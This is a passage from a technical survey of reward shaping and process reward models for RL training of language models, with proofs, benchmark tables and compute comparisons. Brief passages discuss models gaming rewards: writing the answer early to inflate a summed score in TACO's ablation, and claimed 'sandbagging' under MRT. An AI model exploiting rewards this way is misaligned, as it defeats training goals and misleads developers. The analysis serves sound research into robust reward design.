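| Outcome and Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
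| Outcome and Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Outcome, Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Clip and Delta prevented the collapse but added little accuracy over outcome rewards alone. Across six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the two together changed greedy accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 points and raised sampling accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The learned outcome score made no difference, probably because the verifier already supplied the same information more accurately.

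### The shaping theorem

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a different way of subtracting neighbouring scores cannot change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko (2026) restate the result in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* and apply it to simulated robots.

Let s be a state, which for a language model is the prompt and the text so far. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, such as a PRM's estimate that the solution will succeed. Potential-based reward shaping adds the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

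F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count less. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, so setting γ to 1 means no discounting.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over a response with n steps, from the prompt s₀ to the finished response sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential of every finished response is zero, the sum reduces to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. Shaping therefore lowers the average reward of every policy by the same amount, so the best policies stay the same.

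Here are two three-step responses to the same prompt, with γ = 1. The PRM prefers the first.

| Response | Quantity | Prompt | After step 1 | After step 2 | End | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Potential | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | |
| A | Shaping reward | – | +0.40 | +0.05 | −0.95 | −0.50 |
| B | Potential | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| B | Shaping reward | – | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.50 |

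Response A gains more from its first two steps but loses all of that gain at the end. On this prompt, the terse style would earn 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 on average and the elaborate style 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, whatever process scores they get. Potential-based shaping therefore passes the optimum test even if the PRM is wrong about every step. None of the other ways of using process scores covered so far has this guarantee. According to Müller and Kudenko, the guarantee also holds if the potential changes during training, so developers can keep updating the scorer.

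The proof has three conditions. The potential must be zero at the end of every response, including one that stops at the length limit. The potential can depend only on the prompt and the text so far, not on whether the answer turns out to be right. And the discount in F must be the same as the discount the algorithm uses to add up rewards.

Müller and Kudenko meet the first condition by setting the potential to zero in every final state. In all other states, the potential comes from a model trained on a small vision language model's judgments of which of two images shows a robot closer to its goal. They chose a judge that needs less compute but is less accurate because errors in the potential can slow learning but cannot make a worse policy optimal.

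### What shaping can and cannot teach

The guarantee also means that shaping can help only when the algorithm gives different steps different credit. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards of every response to a prompt add up to the same constant, −Φ(s₀). GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so this constant cancels and the advantages are the same as without a process score. A group whose responses all get the same final-answer reward still has zero advantages.

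If the algorithm credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards, the later potentials cancel, leaving the outcome minus the potential just before the step. For example, if a strong first step raises the potential from 0.25 to 0.9, the credit is the outcome minus 0.25 for the first step and the outcome minus 0.9 for the second.

| Step | Potential before it | Credit if the answer is right | Credit if the answer is wrong |
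|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.90 |

The first step gets most of the credit if the answer is right, but the later steps get most of the blame if it is wrong, because the solution was going well after the first step. This division is sensible, but it affects only the noise in the updates. The potential before a step does not depend on what the model writes next, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged.

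As a result, on a problem that the model never solves, the updates from shaping with full returns average to zero, though individual updates may be nonzero. VeriGate does push the model in a particular direction on such problems, but it risks reinforcing the PRM's mistakes.

Shaping can give an algorithm such a direction if the algorithm credits each step only with its own change in potential. The first step in the table would then get +0.65 from the process score, even in a wrong solution. But later changes would no longer cancel that credit, so if the PRM overrates the step, training reinforces the mistake.

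Kim and Yun (2026) made a similar trade-off in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. They trained models to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks each step. They describe their step rewards as an approximation of potential-based shaping, where the potential is the chance of completing the proof and drops to zero after an error. However, they credit each step only with its own reward, because adding up later rewards made training unstable. This loses the exact guarantee, but the risk is smaller than with a PRM because Lean does not accept invalid steps.

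### A proof that leaves out the final score

If the final potential is not zero, the shaping rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The term Φ(s₀) is still a constant, but γⁿΦ(sₙ) is the discounted score of the finished response, so shaping that was supposed to be neutral becomes an ordinary process bonus with all the problems of a weighted sum.

A proof by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, makes this mistake. They trained a Thinking Reward Model (TRM) to compare pairs of reasoning traces that both reach the right answer, and combined its score with the verifier's result:

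R = outcome × (1 − α + α × σ(TRM score))

Since σ keeps the score between 0 and 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and a right answer earns between 0.8 and 1 when α = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues state that this reward has the same optimal policies as the outcome reward alone.

Their proof defines the potential of a partial response as its TRM score if the final answer is right, and as zero otherwise. They set the prompt's score to zero and add up the shaping rewards, which leaves γⁿ times the score of the finished correct response. This term is the bonus they want to justify, but the theorem requires it to be zero, which would eliminate the bonus.

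The rest of the proof rewrites the equation for the value of each step under the best policy, without treating the last step separately. The value at the end of a response is zero because no rewards follow, but the rewritten equation holds only if that value is minus the final potential. The potential also breaks the second condition, because the same half-finished solution would have two different potentials depending on whether the model later gets the answer right.

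Both the claim and its proof are wrong. Suppose the terse style is correct 60% of the time and its correct responses have TRM scores of 0.2 after applying σ. Its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.504. An elaborate style with scores of 0.9 would have a higher expected reward even if it were correct only 52% of the time, since 0.52 × 0.98 = 0.510. In general, a policy can have a higher expected reward than another with as little as 80% of its accuracy. A model that could write any response at will would still produce a correct one, but only the one with the highest TRM score, so the set of optimal policies would be smaller than under the outcome reward.

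In the experiments, training with the TRM reward gave higher average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks than training with the verifier alone: 46.0% versus 44.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 24.2% versus 20.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Using ReasonFlux-PRM-7B in the same formula gave 44.5% and 23.2%, respectively. These gains are evidence that a multiplicative gate with a small α works, but they are not evidence of policy invariance.

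### SHAPE's discount for long steps

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately breaks the third condition to make solutions shorter. The method splits a response into segments at points where the model was uncertain about the next token. At each boundary, it makes the model answer immediately, eight times, and uses the share of correct answers as the potential. Because the potential comes from the verifier rather than a learned scorer, a segment cannot raise it just by sounding convincing.

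The advantage of the segment between boundaries k and k + 1 is

Aₖ = outcome + α(γₖΦₖ₊₁ − Φₖ)

The discount γₖ falls with the length Lₖ of the segment:

γₖ = max(γ_min, 1 − (1 − γ_min) × Lₖ/L_ref)

L_ref is a fixed reference length. Ai and colleagues used α = 0.3 and γ_min = 0.9. If a segment of the reference length raises the potential from 0.25 to 0.75, its shaping term is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.425. For a segment one-fifth as long, γₖ is 0.98 and the term is 0.485. A long segment that leaves the potential at 0.75 has a term of −0.075. SHAPE then adjusts the advantage of each token, giving more weight to tokens where the model was uncertain.

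Ai and colleagues acknowledge that a variable discount can change the best policy, but they prove that every correct response has a higher total reward than every incorrect one if α is below 0.5. This result corresponds to the order test, but a shorter, less accurate style can still earn a higher average reward. SHAPE also fails the sign test, because a segment that makes progress in a wrong response can get an advantage of up to +0.3 before the token adjustment.

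The table gives average accuracy and response length over five mathematics benchmarks. MRT (Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning) is an earlier method that uses the same kind of potential.

| Starting model | GRPO | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 tokens | 51.9%, 4,632 tokens | 54.7%, 4,165 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 tokens | 57.1%, 4,238 tokens | 59.4%, 3,765 tokens |
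| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 tokens | 74.2%, 8,295 tokens | 77.5%, 7,404 tokens |

With SHAPE, all three models were more accurate and gave shorter responses. The length-dependent discount explains part of the reduction in length. With the discount fixed at 0.9 for every segment, the smallest model's responses were 13% longer on AIME 2024 and 22% longer on AIME 2025. Setting the minimum discount to 0.7 made its responses about a quarter shorter than with SHAPE, but Ai and colleagues report that performance collapsed. At that discount, a segment that raises the potential from 5/8 to 7/8 gets a reward of 0.7 × 0.875 − 0.625 = −0.013, so training penalizes real progress. The ablations don't include γ = 1, which would have separated the benefit of rewarding progress from that of penalizing length.

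Ai and colleagues also argue that MRT encourages "sandbagging", in which a model makes its position worse so that it can get a larger bonus for recovering. They give MRT's advantage as outcome + α(outcome − Φₖ). By the baseline argument, this should not encourage sandbagging, because the potential before a segment doesn't depend on what the model writes in that segment, and a segment that lowers the potential gets no credit for the later bonus. Drops in potential did become more erratic late in MRT training, but something else may have caused this.

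### TACO's before-and-after test

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, apply the same idea to agents that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. TACO (Tool-Augmented Credit Optimization) makes the model answer once just before it runs the code and once after it has examined the result. The answer checker gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The value of the tool call is

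Δ = score after − score before

TACO standardizes Δ within the group and adds it to the training objective with a weight of 0.15, unless Δ is negative. It also uses Δ to determine which parts of the response receive the ordinary outcome advantage.

| Answer before the call | Answer after | Δ | Parts that receive the outcome advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +2 | Whole response |
| Right | Right | 0 | Reasoning before the call |
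| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Reasoning before the call |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | Code and everything after it |

The pseudocode in *TACO* differs from this rule. It always assigns the outcome advantage to the text after the call, so anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between the rule and the pseudocode.

Feng and colleagues cite the shaping theorem in support of Δ, using the correctness of the forced answer as the potential. They call this an argument for soundness rather than an exact guarantee, because they apply Δ to whole responses and standardize it within the group.

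Removing the standardization would not restore the guarantee. The difference starts from the answer just before the tool call, which depends on the model's own reasoning, and ends at a potential that is not zero. Suppose all 8 responses in a group end with the right answer, but one was wrong before the call. Its Δ is +2 and the others' is 0. After standardization and weighting, it gets +0.40 and the others get −0.06. If all the responses are also correctly formatted, the outcome advantages are zero. Training then favors the response that was wrong before the call, including the reasoning that had not yet found the answer.

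The difference is still much harder to exploit than the scores themselves. Feng and colleagues tested a version that rewarded the sum of the two answer scores. A model can raise this sum by writing its answer early in its reasoning, so that both forced answers repeat it. With this reward, accuracy during training rose fastest at first, then levelled off and ended below ordinary GRPO. Writing the answer early leaves Δ unchanged because it raises both scores equally.

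Starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TACO averaged 68.1% on twelve image benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier agent of its kind. On five of those benchmarks, it averaged 72.0%, while a version that used the sum of the scores instead of their difference averaged 67.5%. Giving every token the outcome advantage lowered the average to 70.0%. The 4.5-point gap between the difference and the sum is better evidence for rewarding the change in score than the comparison with earlier agents, which also reflects different training data.

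## How the methods compare in accuracy, cost and scope

The methods differ most in which responses the process score can affect and in what they do when the verifier gives every response the same result. The table covers methods that use a fixed learned scorer. The order and sign results apply to groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses. The numerical limits are for groups of 8 responses.

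| Method | What the score may change | Tests passed | All responses incorrect | All responses correct | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | Nothing | All three | No signal | No signal | None |
| Blended reward | Every reward | Order if b < 0.5, sign if b ≤ 0.125 | Score alone, at full size | Score alone, at full size | PRM on every response |
| Separately standardized rewards | Every advantage | Order if b < 0.33, sign if b ≤ 0.125 | Score alone, scaled by b | Score alone, scaled by b | PRM on every response |
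| PROGRS | Every advantage | Order if λ ≤ 2, sign if λ ≤ 0.44 | Centered score, scaled by λ | Every advantage is positive | PRM on every response |
| PAPO | Advantages of correct responses | Order, and sign for incorrect responses only | No signal | Score alone, at full size | Judge on correct responses |
| HERO | Rewards within each band | Order if α + β < 1, sign if α = β ≤ 0.07 | Score alone, at full size | Score alone, at full size | Reward model on every response |
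| Product of the rewards | Rewards of correct responses | Order except for ties, and sign for incorrect responses only | No signal | Score alone, at full size | Scorer on correct responses |
| VeriGate | Advantages in all-incorrect groups | Order and sign | Step scores, at full size | No signal | PRM on all-incorrect groups |
| PROF | The choice of training responses | Sign, and order except for ties | No signal | No signal | Twice the sampling, PRM on every response |
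| PURE | Every step's advantage | None | Score alone | Score alone | PRM on every response |
| VPPO | Advantages within incorrect responses | Order | Favors sound openings | No signal | PRM on incorrect responses |
| Step scores as token weights | The division of an advantage among steps | Order and sign | No signal | No signal | Judge on each scored step |
| Potential-based shaping | Credit for each step | All three | No effect on average | No effect on average | PRM on every response |

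Potential-based shaping is the only method here that uses a process score and still passes the optimum test. It passes because, with full returns, the score does not affect the average update.

PROGRS centers the scores of incorrect responses only, which explains its entry for all-correct groups. Correct responses keep their raw scores, so when the whole group is correct, every advantage lies between 0 and λ. Training then makes all the sampled solutions more likely and unsampled ones less likely, though many of those would also be correct. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues report that centering the correct responses too gave worse results in preliminary experiments.

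### Direct comparisons

Few experiments compare these methods under the same conditions. The broadest comes from Rezaei Ravari and colleagues, who implemented four other ways of using the PRM's scores and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with groups of 4:

- **Global centering** subtracts the mean process score of the whole group from every response.
- **Rank shaping** converts the scores into pairwise comparisons between responses.
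- **Step shaping** rewards each step separately, without the penalty for unstable scores.
- **PRM filtering** discards responses with unstable scores before training.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last row is the outcome-only run with groups of 8.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | MinervaMath | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global centering | 13.3 | 3.0 | 50.8 | 63.8 | 14.1 | 30.4 |
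| Rank shaping | 3.0 | 8.3 | 35.0 | 60.9 | 12.2 | 24.4 |
| Step shaping | 5.7 | 4.3 | 44.0 | 65.7 | 18.3 | 28.9 |
| PRM filtering | 6.7 | 3.0 | 47.0 | 63.0 | 15.7 | 27.4 |
| PROGRS | 10.7 | 12.0 | 50.3 | 74.1 | 23.6 | 35.7 |
| Outcome only, groups of 8 | 8.7 | 12.3 | 48.8 | 68.4 | 14.6 | 31.3 |

Global centering is ahead of PROGRS on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, although the paper states that PROGRS is best on all six benchmarks. PROGRS has a clear lead on the three larger ones.

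All four alternatives score below the outcome-only run on MATH-500. The methods themselves may reduce accuracy, or their groups of 4 responses may be too small. No outcome-only run used groups of 4, so the results can't distinguish these explanations. Reducing the group size from 16 to 8 lowered outcome-only accuracy by just 1.3 points. If going from 8 to 4 lowered accuracy by about the same amount, the outcome-only result would be around 67%, still above all four alternatives.

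Global centering is the most informative alternative because it reduces noise, as centering in PROGRS does, but doesn't add PROGRS's small extra reward for correct answers. Suppose that one response in a group of 4 is correct with a process score of 0.8, and that the incorrect ones average 0.56. At λ = 0.5, the process term puts the correct response 0.40 above the average incorrect one under PROGRS and 0.12 above it under global centering. The outcome advantages already differ by 2.31, so the total gap is only about 12% larger under PROGRS. That alone seems unlikely to produce a 10-point difference on MATH-500, and the tuning of the alternatives may also have contributed.

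The filtering result is weak evidence about PROF, because PROF samples extra responses and ranks correct and incorrect ones separately, whereas this version removes responses from a group of only 4.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also compare PROGRS with published results for PROF and for PRL (Process Reward Learning), which derives process rewards from the reinforcement learning objective itself. All three methods started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The table also includes the outcome-only results from the PROGRS and PROF papers.

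| Benchmark | Outcome only (PROGRS paper) | PROGRS | Outcome only (PROF paper) | PROF | PRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 48.8% | 60.5% | 44.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| MATH-500 | 68.4% | 74.8% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 71.0% |
| MinervaMath | 14.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 30.0% | 28.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.3% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 36.1% | 33.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 8.7% | 10.2% | 9.0% | 9.6% | 9.2% |

PROF and PRL both beat PROGRS on MinervaMath, but so does the outcome-only run from the PROF paper. The difference must therefore come largely from the training setup. Ye and colleagues drew on about 860,000 varied problems, while Rezaei Ravari and colleagues used only the hardest level of MATH.

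PROGRS gains more over its baseline than PROF does on every benchmark. Some of that gain comes from a difference in testing, because the PROGRS results in this table average 16 sampled attempts, while its baseline used greedy decoding. Switching from greedy decoding to the 16-attempt average alone raised the PROGRS model's score on OlympiadBench from 35.1% to 38.0%.

The advantage of PROGRS is much less clear with a 7-billion-parameter model. With groups of 8, PROGRS scored 81.5% on MATH-500, compared with 77.3% for the better of two outcome-only runs. But on AMC 2023 it scored 57.0%, compared with 66.0% for the outcome-only run. The outcome-only run also averaged slightly higher across the six benchmarks, at 42.6% compared with 42.1%. PROGRS with groups of 4 averaged only 36.6%, so the finding that it needs fewer responses did not hold for the larger model.

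### Should the score apply to correct or incorrect responses?

HERO's experiments suggest that a graded score helps most among incorrect responses. When Tao and colleagues graded only the incorrect responses and gave every correct response the same reward, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on tests with easily checked answers and from 62.2% to 68.4% on those with harder-to-check answers. In Ye and colleagues' experiments with PROF, however, selecting among correct responses helped more than selecting among incorrect ones. PAPO scores only correct responses and VeriGate scores only groups with no correct response, but neither paper tests the opposite choice.

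Part of the conflict comes from how each method uses the score. HERO can make the model more likely to produce a promising wrong solution, especially when every response in the group is wrong. Because PROF cannot do this, its experiments could not have shown the main benefit that HERO gets from incorrect responses.

The scorers also suit different tasks. HERO's reward model estimates how likely a whole solution is to be correct, which can help it recognize near misses and right answers that the verifier rejected. PROF averages step scores, so a wrong solution with many sound steps can score high. PAPO's rubric gives 0 to any solution with a fatal error, so most wrong solutions would tie. The PROF and PAPO scorers are more useful for comparing correct responses, which can still contain flaws. In the PROF experiments, Claude judged about a quarter of the base model's correct responses flawed.

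The training data determines how often each kind of group appears. With groups of 8, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time produces an all-incorrect group 43% of the time and almost never an all-correct one. At a success rate of 90%, these figures reverse. Tan and colleagues removed problems that a reference model never solved, which favors a method that scores correct responses. Agrawal and colleagues kept such problems, which were nearly half of the MATH prompts for their smaller model before training.

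As a model improves, more of its groups become entirely correct, so the stage of training matters too. In the PAPO run, the share of groups with a nonzero process advantage grew from about 30% to 70%. PAPO and outcome-only training improved at similar rates early on, but PAPO pulled ahead later. Its average gain in mathematics also increased with model size, from 2.1 points at 3 billion parameters to 3.6 at 7 billion and 4.9 at 14 billion. VeriGate's average gain, by contrast, was smaller for its larger model. Both trends fit the idea that weak models benefit more from scores on failures and strong models from scores on successes, although VeriGate's larger model also used a different training setup.

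The BSR experiments are the cleanest test because they varied only which attempts received a bonus. Ranking failed attempts helped more than ranking successful ones. The agent solved about a third of its tasks, so the result may not apply to models that succeed more often than they fail.

### What the scorer costs

Comparing methods by the number of responses they sample can leave out the compute used by the scorer. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues acknowledge that their efficiency figures do not fully account for running the PRM, which could substantially increase the compute needed for training.

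Ye and colleagues included this cost when they compared PROF with GRPO. Their estimate is

cost = sampling + 3 × training + PRM scoring

The factor of 3 reflects that updating a model takes more arithmetic than running it. Both methods sampled 16 responses, but GRPO trained on all 16 and PROF on only 8. With the same total compute, PROF gained almost 2 points more than GRPO. Its lead was especially large on problems that the starting model had never solved.

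The table applies their formula to several runs. One unit is the compute needed to run the policy once over one response, and the PRM's compute is assumed to grow in proportion to its size.

| Run | Sampling | Training | PRM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7B policy, 7B PRM** | | | | |
| GRPO, 4 responses | 4 | 12 | 0 | 16 |
| PROF, 8 sampled and 4 kept | 8 | 12 | 8 | 28 |
| GRPO, 16 responses | 16 | 48 | 0 | 64 |
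| PROF, 16 sampled and 8 kept | 16 | 24 | 16 | 56 |
| **1.5B policy, 7B PRM** | | | | |
| Outcome only, 8 responses | 8 | 24 | 0 | 32 |
| PROGRS, 4 responses | 4 | 12 | 19 | 35 |
| Outcome only, 16 responses | 16 | 48 | 0 | 64 |
| PROGRS, 8 responses | 8 | 24 | 37 | 69 |

PROF's main experiments use about 75% more compute per prompt than their baseline, so the test at matched compute is fairer evidence for the method. PROGRS samples half as many responses, but running the PRM uses up all the compute this saves. With the smaller model, PROGRS is still more accurate than outcome-only training for about the same compute.

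These figures count arithmetic operations, not time. Writing a response usually takes longer than scoring one of the same length, because a model writes one token at a time but can read many at once. A judge that writes out its reasoning is therefore slow. Tan and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses per training step. Late in training, about 60% of these were correct, so the judge wrote roughly 600 analyses per step. They ran this 20-billion-parameter judge across two GPUs.

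VeriGate limits computation by calling the PRM only for groups in which every answer is wrong. For the smaller model on MATH, it would make fewer than half as many calls as a method that scores every group. PRIME needs no separate PRM, but training and running its second model made each step take 28% longer.

### Models, subjects and test sets

Most of the evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen models with at most 14 billion parameters, tested on mathematics problems. Results with other model families are less consistent. HERO improved OctoThinker-8B, but one of PROF's two versions, which relied on a Qwen-trained PRM, made LLaMA-3.2-3B worse.

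The solutions were also short. Ye and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens per response, and Tan and colleagues allowed 8,192. Agrawal and colleagues allowed their smaller model only 512 during training, so some of the responses that VeriGate treated as failures may simply have been cut off. Solutions in the PROGRS experiments typically had 12 to 18 steps. Step scores could behave differently in solutions with hundreds of steps, where a PRM has more chances to make a mistake.

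PAPO's benefits may extend beyond mathematics. Models trained with it only on mathematics problems scored higher on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, than models trained with outcome rewards alone. The gains were 13.2, 2.3 and 4.0 points for the Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 10.1 points for Qwen3-4B.

The experiments on agents include somewhat larger models, with 32 billion parameters for BSR and 30 billion for the method that uses step scores as token weights, but the gains are small.

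Several of the mathematics benchmarks are too small to separate methods that differ by a few points. The developers of each method ran most of the comparisons themselves. Pan and colleagues warn that gains from a new reward are hard to interpret and reproduce because the algorithm, training data and sampling settings also affect the result.

### Step-level credit without a scorer

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that it still assigns some credit to individual steps whenever responses in a group begin with the same tokens.

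In the group of 8 with 2 correct responses, correct responses have an advantage of +1.73 and incorrect ones −0.58. If both correct responses and two of the incorrect ones open with the same sentence, the advantages applied to that sentence add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.31, or +0.58 per response. The sentence therefore becomes more likely, even though it also begins two incorrect responses. A PRM that scored the sentence by the share of its continuations that succeed would give it 0.5. Subtracting the group's mean of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.433 gives the same +0.58.

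If every token in the group has equal weight and the model makes only one update per batch, so that clipping has no effect, GRPO is provably equivalent to training with a PRM that scores each shared passage by the average outcome of the responses containing it. *Math-Shepherd* estimates its step labels in a similar way, but samples extra completions to do so.

Responses in the same group often share an opening. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found at least some overlap in 99.8% of groups of 6 and in all groups of 36. A single shared token counts as overlap, so these percentages do not measure how much reasoning the responses share. The overlapping portion grew considerably as the model improved and its responses became more alike.

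Sullivan and Koller argue that GRPO gives common openings too much influence. In their example, six responses have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5. The third, fourth and fifth share an opening and average 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42. The opening therefore has an advantage of −0.22, and GRPO applies it three times, which makes the third response, the best of the six, harder to reach.

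The λ-GRPO correction divides each token's contribution by the number of responses that share the text up to that point. An opening shared by three responses then counts once instead of three times. Here λ refers to a set of responses with a shared opening, not to a weight as in PROGRS. Finding the shared openings added only about 10 seconds to an entire training run.

The gradient of the average reward weights each opening by how often the model writes it. λ-GRPO's correction removes that weighting, so a rare opening that appears in one response counts as much as a common one that appears in five. This helps the model explore, but it has the drawback of giving more influence to results based on a single sample.

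The correction helped on an artificial task in which the model chose left or right four times. One path earned a reward of 1, paths that began the same way earned a negative reward, and all others earned 0.7. Across six versions of the task, the trained model chose the best path 0% to 40% of the time with GRPO and 36% to 75% of the time with λ-GRPO. Sullivan and Koller designed the task to expose the flaw, so the difference should be smaller on ordinary problems.

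They also trained two small language models on mathematics problems, with and without a KL term. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Model | KL weight | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0 | 51.8% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 51.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0 | 8.1% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
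| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.04 | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

λ-GRPO did better in 15 of the 20 individual comparisons. It also reached its highest validation accuracy in less than half as many steps, and that accuracy was more than 10% higher on average. The largest gap, 7.4 points, partly reflects a GRPO run that left the model worse than before training. The 3.5-point gain with a KL term is a better guide to what the correction adds for the Qwen model.

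These gains are similar in size to many PRM gains and require almost no extra computation, which makes λ-GRPO a useful baseline for any method that adds a scorer. But Sullivan and Koller compared it only with ordinary GRPO, so the results do not show that it can replace a PRM. GRPO's implicit step scores depend entirely on final answers. In a uniform group, every shared passage has the same average outcome as the group, so all advantages remain zero. The scores also cannot distinguish a response that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning from one whose reasoning is sound, and two responses that make the same argument in different words share no credit.
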